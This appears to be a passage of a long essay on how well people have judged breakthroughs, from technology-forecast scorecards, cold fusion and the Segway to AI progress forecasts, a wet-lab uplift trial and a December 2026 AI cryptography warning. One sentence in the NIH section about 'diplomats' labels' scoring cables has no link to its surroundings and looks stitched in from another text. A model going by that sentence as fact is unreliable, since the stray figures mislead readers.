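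In *SciImpact*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could pick which of two papers or other research products had the greater impact. A small model they had trained for the task did best overall, with an accuracy of about 70% for citations, 64% for mentions in patents and 84% for prizes, where guessing would give 50%. Nobel Prize-winning papers were the easiest to pick out, probably in part because the models' training data discussed them. Zhu and colleagues argue that memorization cannot explain most of the models' accuracy, because extra training improved it so much. But that training might also have taught the model to make better use of what it had memorized. *Proof of Time* (2026) has a cleaner design, which freezes the evidence at January 2025 and scores predictions against citations and awards from that November.

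Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health try to predict which topics, rather than which papers, will produce breakthroughs. Their method sorts about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics, according to *Making Our Own Luck*, an account by one of the researchers. The NIH says its tool can detect topics likely to produce a breakthrough two to twelve years ahead. A related preprint, *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, reports that a model flagged 80% of the topics behind a set of approved drugs in advance, and 65% at least eight years before approval. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. The diplomats' labels scored 0.86 when half the cables were historic but 0.05 on the whole archive, so the drug result is impressive only if unsuccessful topics were about as common in the test as they are in reality.

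### Whether money judged better than juries

Share prices were a less reliable guide to the value of a single invention than juries were to a paper's later citations. Juries picked the paper with more citations in 72% to 78% of comparisons, whereas a bet on the three-day share price would have found the more valuable patent about 52% of the time. The two tests are not equivalent, since researchers both sit on the juries and supply the citations, while a patent's value depends on customers and courts. But the gap is too wide for this difference to explain all of it. Jurors also read the papers, while few shareholders of a large company have reason to study one of its patents.

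Share prices are more informative when a firm's patents are added up over a year, because much of the noise cancels out. They then indicate which firms will grow and which will lose business, something prize juries do not try to judge. Specialists' citations come more slowly than price changes or prizes, but they cover far more work than prizes do, and they arrive within about five years for most papers that become well known.

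Share prices also exist only for listed companies. Of the transistor, the early internet, recombinant DNA and AlexNet, only the transistor came from a listed company. The others came from a government agency and universities, which had no shares for investors to buy at the time of the invention.

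## Technology forecasts scored afterwards, and revolutions that did not come

Unlike juries and investors, who judge things that already exist, forecasters make predictions before an invention appears. Some have published long lists of expected inventions, which other people later checked. These lists include the failures that studies of famous inventions leave out.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

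In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight technologists and futurists rated each forecast from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, "What were they thinking?" A 3 meant it might still happen. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

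About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts straight to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. The economist John Kay similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicine than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

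To handle vague forecasts, the panel averaged its judges' separate readings. The judges differed widely over how many of the 100 innovations had occurred, and they agreed least on ambiguous items such as new techniques for keeping fit. The futurist Andy Hines later scored the same list alone. He counted 49% as clearly having occurred and another 25% as close, so a lenient judge could have reported 74%.

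Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean that they expected that many to come true or only that they thought that many were likely. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave these even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability between about 17% and 83%. They must have thought the main 100 more likely than that, so they should have expected at least 83 to come true, but only about 45 did.

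### How the test changes the score

Other studies give success rates from about 10% to nearly 90%, partly because they define success differently.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in roughly 2020. Their five sources included a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, with at least four judging each one. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale, or used one, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies such as sensors and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles.

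Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to check, which probably raised the score. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably lowered the score. Some forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted that aircraft would carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft, and another that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have a laser weapon. One forecast in such a pair will usually come true whatever happens, so these pairs pull the average towards one half.

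*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a stricter test. The event had to happen close to its predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. If a 1995 forecast predicted a weapon for 2020, the allowed error would be 7.5 years, so the weapon would have to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail this test, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead passed the stricter test.

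*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts on technology, population, energy and other subjects, and verified 435. Of those, 152 succeeded (35%), including 47 of the 128 on technology (37%). The analysts used a standard dictionary to interpret vague terms and recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed. About 41% of the verified forecasts needed a moderate amount of interpretation or a lot.

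Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion, but Mullins cannot separate the effect of the method from those of the subject and the source document. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, and some of them were loosely worded. For example, the study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. Many of the trend forecasts concerned the growth of cities, which changes slowly.

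Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, drew few conclusions from it. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that old forecasters seldom stated their confidence and that nobody recorded what a well-informed person would have guessed at the time. Without that record, a forecaster can score highly by predicting only what everyone expects. Many forecasts cannot be scored at all. In 1964, for instance, somebody predicted "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without saying how accurate they would have to be.

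### Forty announced breakthroughs

None of these studies counts misses, the important technologies that forecasters left out. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, tried to count both kinds of error. The magazine *Technology Review* named 40 "breakthrough technologies" in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, and said they would soon have a profound impact on the economy and daily life. Funk excluded seven of them as too vague and looked up sales for the other 33, mostly for 2015.

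Only four of the 33 technologies on the magazine's lists had sales above $10 billion. These were data mining, biometrics, distributed storage and power grid control. Another 21 had sales below $1 billion. Funk also found eight technologies that had passed $10 billion but never appeared on the lists, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. By the $10 billion standard, the lists' precision was 4 of 33, or 12%. Their recall was at most 4 of 12, or 33%, because Funk did not claim to have found every miss.

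Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university researchers. Many of its picks were research fields, such as glycomics, while the technologies it missed were mostly products that cheaper chips and faster internet connections had made possible. His explanation is plausible, but he had no comparable list from people in business to test it against. His scoring was also somewhat arbitrary. He gave the magazine credit for "big data" because it had named data mining, but no credit for cloud computing, although it had named grid computing and distributed storage.

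Funk may also have checked too early. Natural language processing, which the magazine chose in 2001, was one of its more modest results in 2017, with sales of $1–5 billion. Today's chatbots are a form of it, so it now looks like one of the magazine's best choices. He excluded "universal translation" as too vague, but ordinary phones now translate speech.

| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
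|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | A good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system existed | 76%, with partial credit |
| Mullins | 128 long-range technology forecasts | It happened near the predicted date | 37% |
| Funk | 33 "breakthroughs" | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

The lists covered different subjects, so the table does not compare the forecasters fairly. But it suggests that people are much better at predicting that a device will exist than at predicting when it will arrive or whether it will matter.

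### Predicting life in 2020

Forecasts about how people will live with a technology are even harder to score. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts in a field did no better than other people.

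Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center surveyed experts about what digital life would be like in 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) looked back at their forecasts on eight topics. Of the experts, 57% correctly doubted that English would displace other languages online. Virtual reality spread less than some had expected. In one survey, 72% thought the internet would make governments and businesses much more efficient and responsive. One respondent, Stephen Downes, said in 2020 that he was surprised by how slowly organizations had changed.

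The largest majority, 81%, agreed that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence and that people would "become smarter and make better choices". Nobody can score that statement as simply right or wrong, because it combines several claims and does not define intelligence. Vogels and colleagues cite research supporting each side. Jamais Cascio, who had taken the optimistic side, admitted that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion.

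The three researchers judged the outcomes themselves, with help from interviews, and gave no success rate. The experts were volunteers, so they may not have been typical. On five of the seven questions for which the summary gives a figure, the majority was between 51% and 57%, so the experts hardly had a shared view to score.

### Superconductors in 1987

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, so it wastes no power as heat. Until 1986 every known superconductor had to be colder than about 23 degrees above absolute zero (23 K), which usually meant cooling it with expensive liquid helium. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, saw signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in a ceramic, and cautiously put "possible" in the title of their paper. Early in 1987 Maw-Kuen Wu, Paul Chu and their colleagues reached 93 K with a related ceramic, which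 could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, a cheap liquid that boils at 77 K.

In March about 2,000 physicists crowded into a session in New York that lasted until after three in the morning. *Time* put superconductors on its cover in May. In July President Reagan told a conference in Washington that superconductors had brought the country to the threshold of a new age, and announced a plan to commercialize them. People expected levitating trains, power lines that lost no energy and much faster computers. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October.

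Few people doubted the discovery for long, because other laboratories could bake the ceramic from ordinary chemicals and many confirmed the result within weeks. Within the year, people began to doubt that it would be useful. The material was brittle, and in bulk it could carry only a small current before it stopped superconducting. In 1988 researchers at IBM showed that the current it could carry fell steeply wherever neighbouring crystal grains pointed in different directions. A long wire contains a vast number of grains, so manufacturers had to learn to line them up along kilometres of tape, and they only began to do so on a commercial scale in the 2000s.

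The new superconductors now carry power in a few short city cables and produce very strong fields in experimental fusion magnets. Most hospital scanners still use the older metal kind, cooled with helium. Contemporaries were right about the science and about why cheap cooling mattered, but they underestimated how hard it would be to make good wire. The new superconductors have not changed how large numbers of people live, so by that standard the excitement of 1987 has so far been a false alarm, though fusion power could still change that.

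### Cold fusion in 1989

On 23 March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Both were respected chemists, and Fleischmann was a fellow of the Royal Society. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected in a palladium rod, and the jar gave off more heat than they could explain. The university's press release suggested that the process could provide inexhaustible energy.

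Physicists were sceptical from the start, because the nuclei of atoms repel each other and normally fuse only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. They also asked where the neutrons were. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half the time they emit a neutron. One watt of heat requires

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second,

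which should produce more than 800 billion neutrons every second. Anyone who stayed near the jar would have received a fatal dose within hours. Pons and Fleischmann reported millions of times fewer neutrons than that, and they were in good health.

Within three weeks, Texas A&M University reported excess heat and the Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons. About 7,000 chemists applauded Pons at a meeting in Dallas, and Utah's legislature voted $5 million for the research. But Georgia Tech withdrew its result within days, after finding that its detector reacted to heat, and Texas A&M later found a fault in its measurements.

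On 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, a team from the California Institute of Technology told physicists in Baltimore that it had carefully repeated the experiment and found no fusion. Its chemist, Nathan Lewis, argued that Pons and Fleischmann had not stirred the liquid properly, so a thermometer in one place could not show how much heat the whole jar produced. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for cold fusion and recommended against a special research programme. A few enthusiasts kept working on it, and a team funded by Google tried again decades later but failed.

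Two years before cold fusion, the superconductors had seemed almost as surprising, and some people probably believed Pons because they remembered how quickly other laboratories had confirmed that discovery. But laboratories that tested cold fusion got conflicting results, which became weaker as the measurements improved.

### The Segway in 2001

In January 2001 journalists obtained a book proposal about a secret machine by Dean Kamen, an inventor known for medical devices. According to the proposal, Steve Jobs of Apple thought people would design cities around it, and the investor John Doerr compared it to the internet. Readers spent most of the year guessing what it was. In December Kamen revealed the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that balanced itself while the rider stood on it. He told *Time* that it would do to the car what the car had done to the horse and buggy. He planned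 for his factory to be able to make 40,000 a month.

The Segway worked as Kamen had promised, so a laboratory test could not have shown whether people would adopt it. But it cost about $5,000 and was too heavy to carry up stairs, and San Francisco soon banned it from pavements. When the company recalled every machine in September 2003, it had sold about 6,000. By the time production ended in 2020, it had sold about 140,000, equal to three and a half months of the planned output.

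Some of the people who praised the Segway also had doubts about it. Jobs had told Kamen's team in private that he disliked the design, but his leaked compliments reached the public first. Kamen may have been right that people wanted small electric vehicles for short trips. From 2017, many city dwellers rented electric kick scooters, which were lighter and far cheaper than the Segway. The Chinese company that had bought Segway made many of them.

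### Testing the hype cycle

The research firm Gartner has a popular theory of such episodes called the hype cycle. A new technology attracts excessive enthusiasm, falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then gradually becomes useful and widespread. Since 1995 Gartner has published yearly charts that place dozens of technologies along this curve. Gartner says that technologies often take three to five years to move through the cycle, and that some never complete it.

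In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the technology investor Michael Mullany looked back at past hype cycle charts. Some entries from 1995, such as object-oriented programming, had become so common that nobody remarked on them. "Emergent computing" had disappeared. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready but took decades to mature. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes Mullany's conclusion, reached after he checked every chart from 2000 to 2016, that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He thinks people believe in the cycle because they misremember how technologies arrived, which is roughly what we would expect from hindsight bias.

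The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended this work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If so, about half of all breakthrough technologies fall into the trough, since the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover from it. Predicting that a technology in the trough will recover would therefore be wrong more often than right. Cloud computing and solar power spread without a bust, while carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers have yet to recover from theirs.

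These figures are rough, because they depend on Gartner's own choices and labels. Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006 already past the peak, and that some technologies vanish from later charts. An entry may disappear because the technology failed, or because Gartner renamed it or lost interest. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying. *Comparing technological hype cycles* examines high-temperature superconductivity, gene therapy and internet telephony as a first step towards explaining why hype takes different shapes.

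### Which mistakes recur

Forecasters often get the timing wrong. Contrary to popular belief, Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come later than predicted as earlier, and so did Mullins. But this comparison covers only events that happened, so it leaves out failed forecasts such as human hibernation. When such failures are counted, forecasts are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that forecasts are generally much too optimistic, with mobile phones and computers as important exceptions.

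Forecasters also confuse what engineers can build with what people will want. Kay noted in 1998 that automated grocery stores were technically possible but shoppers did not want them. Excavation with nuclear explosives was one of the worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list. The United States tested it and gave up largely because of the radioactivity. The Segway's backers made a similar mistake. Working prototypes would not have corrected it, because only customers could show how few people wanted to pay for one.

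Mistakes about whether a result is real seem easiest to correct, at least when other laboratories can afford to repeat the experiment. Most physicists rejected cold fusion within about six weeks. But it took a couple of years of poor sales to show that the Segway would not transform cities, and the value of the 1987 superconductors is still uncertain after almost four decades.

Unlike a false alarm, a failure to foresee a technology may leave no public record until the technology is widespread. Of these studies, only Funk's tried to count such misses. Kott and Perconti consider misses as serious as false alarms, because a country that fails to foresee a critical weapon may first learn of it from an enemy.

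## How well people have read AI progress since 2012

It is too early to say how historians will judge the present AI boom, but many forecasts of AI progress included dates and numbers, and some of those dates have passed. Histories of AI usually include two more turning points after AlexNet: the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and the 2022 release of ChatGPT. Specialists saw the value of the transformer quickly, but many of them were slower than the public to see the value of ChatGPT.

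### The transformer

On 12 June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a new kind of neural network for translating text. The best translation networks of the time mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so they were slow to train and tended to lose track of earlier words. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once. For each word, it turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1 and calculates

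*output* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where each *v* is a list of numbers representing one of the words. In "the dog slept because it was tired", a trained network might give "dog" a weight of 0.7 when it processes "it", so its picture of "it" comes mostly from "dog". A text of 1,000 words needs a million such comparisons, but a graphics card can do huge numbers of them at the same time. Researchers could therefore train much larger networks on much more text.

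"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported a model that beat the best previous English-to-German translation results by more than two points on a standard scale, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics cards. The paper proposed trying transformers on images, audio and video next, which later worked well. It did not suggest that a transformer trained on enough text would answer questions or write software.

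*Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, appeared at NIPS in December 2017. Levy (2024), in *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI*, reports that two of its three reviewers were positive and the third thought it was okay. People crowded around the team's poster until security staff made them leave. The three best-paper awards went to other work, including a study of poker programs. The jury therefore missed what was probably the most influential AI paper of the decade, though juries give so few prizes that they miss most important papers.

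Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, was at OpenAI in 2017. He said in 2023 that he had seen what the transformer could do the day after the paper introducing it came out. Hindsight bias may have distorted his memory, but OpenAI did publish its first transformer, GPT, a year later, and Google published another, BERT, four months after that. General newspapers seem to have ignored the paper in 2017, and they had little reason to cover it, since it offered their readers only somewhat better translation.

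### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million by January. Programmers had been able to use similar models for months before the release, and members of the team later told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised them.

Yann LeCun, who had immediately called AlexNet a turning point, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary", though well put together. He was right that OpenAI had mostly combined known methods, just as the hypertext reviewers of 1991 were right that the Web added little to their research. But both mattered because so many people could suddenly use them. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was also cautious, warning in December 2022 that ChatGPT gave "a misleading impression of greatness".

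Several institutions reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers because many were wrong but looked plausible. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red". New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January and reversed the decision in May. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% were by the following August.

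AI researchers also changed their expectations. Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Asilomar, surveys them with colleagues. In the summer of 2022, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the autumn of 2023, the date was 2047. That the date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year suggests that the progress in between surprised them.

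### Forecasts against results

Some of the best-known forecasts after 2012 were too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The same year, Ford promised fully driverless cars for ride services by 2021. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the start-up Ford backed to develop the cars closed in 2022.

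Forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have more often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict what share of a set of competition mathematics problems AI would solve by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

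Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
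|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
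| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row, who answered in December 2024, expected to wait about 30 years but waited less than two. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a Millennium problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, who had responded to the front-page article on deep learning in 2012, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

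Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading percentages. Suppose a program's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects the same gain every year will predict 12% four years later. If the score instead doubles every year, it will reach 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64%. The first two scores fit both patterns, just as two contests were too few to show whether AlexNet was an ordinary advance. Progress had also sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed a rate about halfway between the old one and the new one.

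These misses are correlated. If progress was faster than expected, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue would all beat their forecasts, so six misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. Todd also reviewed his own forecasts, and he writes regularly about the approach of powerful AI. But Steinhardt's forecasters had made the same kind of error before the recent acceleration, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

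Among bolder forecasts, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, did well. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

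AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a worse record than Todd does. Of five famous predictions whose deadlines had passed by September, it counted only the Olympiad gold medal as correct. The other four included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic's prediction that it would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the most prominent predictions and counts a forecast that came true a few months late as a failure. Neither review estimates how often company leaders are right in general.

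### A trial in which AI helped less than expected

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices a stocked laboratory, minimal instructions and eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best chatbots available, some with their safeguards against misuse removed.

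Before the results were known, 77 people predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit from AI, but the benefit forecasters expected would almost certainly have shown up, since 27% would have been about 20 people.

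Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. They overestimated even the group without AI by 23 percentage points, so too much faith in chatbots can't fully explain their error. Parry and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the differences between groups of forecasters uncertain.

The trial mattered because people worry that AI could help someone cause an epidemic. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterward. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. That forecast may be too low, since the models they saw fail are now more than a year old.

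Tests of mathematics and programming measure what a model can do by itself. In the laboratory trial, a beginner also had to ask the model the right questions, judge which answers to trust and keep cells alive by hand. People who extrapolated from test scores to laboratory work didn't account for those steps.

### What people expect now

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports surveys from August in which the company's staff and American adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but their careers and often their shares depend on AI's success, so their confidence is hard to interpret.

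The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved a Millennium problem. Forecasters who have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress may be doing so again, but because the milestone covers every such occupation, a single one in which AI lags could delay it by years.

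### Share prices and bond yields

Investors saw within days that ChatGPT would affect some firms more than others. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work such programs could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in the least exposed.

Investors were slow to see how much demand for chips would follow ChatGPT's release. Nearly six months later, in May 2023, Nvidia's shares jumped 24% in one day after the company forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that seemed cheap to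 build. Nvidia's sales kept growing, and its shares recovered within months.

Interest rates may show what investors expect from AI as a whole. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay more to attract their money. A simple version of the theory is

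*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *x*,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in spending and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. The factor *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, *r* is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10%, it would be 11%.

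Yields are far below that. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) lists a 4.93% yield on ten-year US government bonds for 30 November 2026, part of which only makes up for inflation. Investors as a group do not seem to expect explosive economic growth within ten years, though they might be wrong. Bond prices are a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because an investor who correctly bet on it would not survive to collect the profit.

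In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. By the theory above, this would mean that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or now thought extreme outcomes were less likely. Perhaps the new models were good but not as good as investors had hoped. However, the study covered few releases, and a lot of other news moves bond yields over several weeks.

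### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, officials and investors had to judge an AI discovery that most of them could not see. Cryptography protects bank logins, messages and software with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Widely used methods include elliptic curves and RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should also withstand future quantum computers.

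Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Its notice, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, described "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements. The NSA may have used stronger words because it was describing the discoveries and quantum computers together.

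Readers took the NSA advisory to mean "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends", according to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026). Within hours, Valsorda inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the most common elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare handles much of the internet's traffic, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Other experts, interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

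The warning was unrelated to a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published two days earlier, though many people assumed that the two were connected. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the undisclosed discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark". NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reviewed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

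Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell 11.8% to $51,912 on 3 December, while shares were flat and gold rose (Causa Markets). By 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). These figures imply that it had already dropped from about $82,000 to $59,000 before investors reacted to the warning, so the warning accounts for less than half of the month's fall. The flat share prices suggest that investors feared for bitcoin rather than for banks or the internet. A company's managers can order a change of cryptography, whereas bitcoin's users have to agree on one.

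On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither the companies nor the government have said whether the flaws break the algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

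The companies' plans are more informative than their reassurance. Both brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. An executive order from June had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to switch their most important systems. According to a news report quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), OpenAI's research chief had also told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

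Outsiders can judge the warning once someone publishes the attack and how much work it saves. The best publicly known attack on P-256, a common elliptic curve, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If the secret discovery concerns P-256 and cuts that to 2¹⁰⁰, an attack will still be impractical, and the warning will mainly be a good reason to hurry. If it cuts that to 2⁸⁰, an attack would take about 280 trillion times fewer steps, and a rich government might manage it.

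An absence of attacks would show much less, because there will be none if companies replace the weak methods in time. Nothing happened after Asilomar either, but the scientists there feared hazards that nobody could measure at the time, whereas mathematicians can check whether this weakness exists and how serious it is.

### Old errors and new ones

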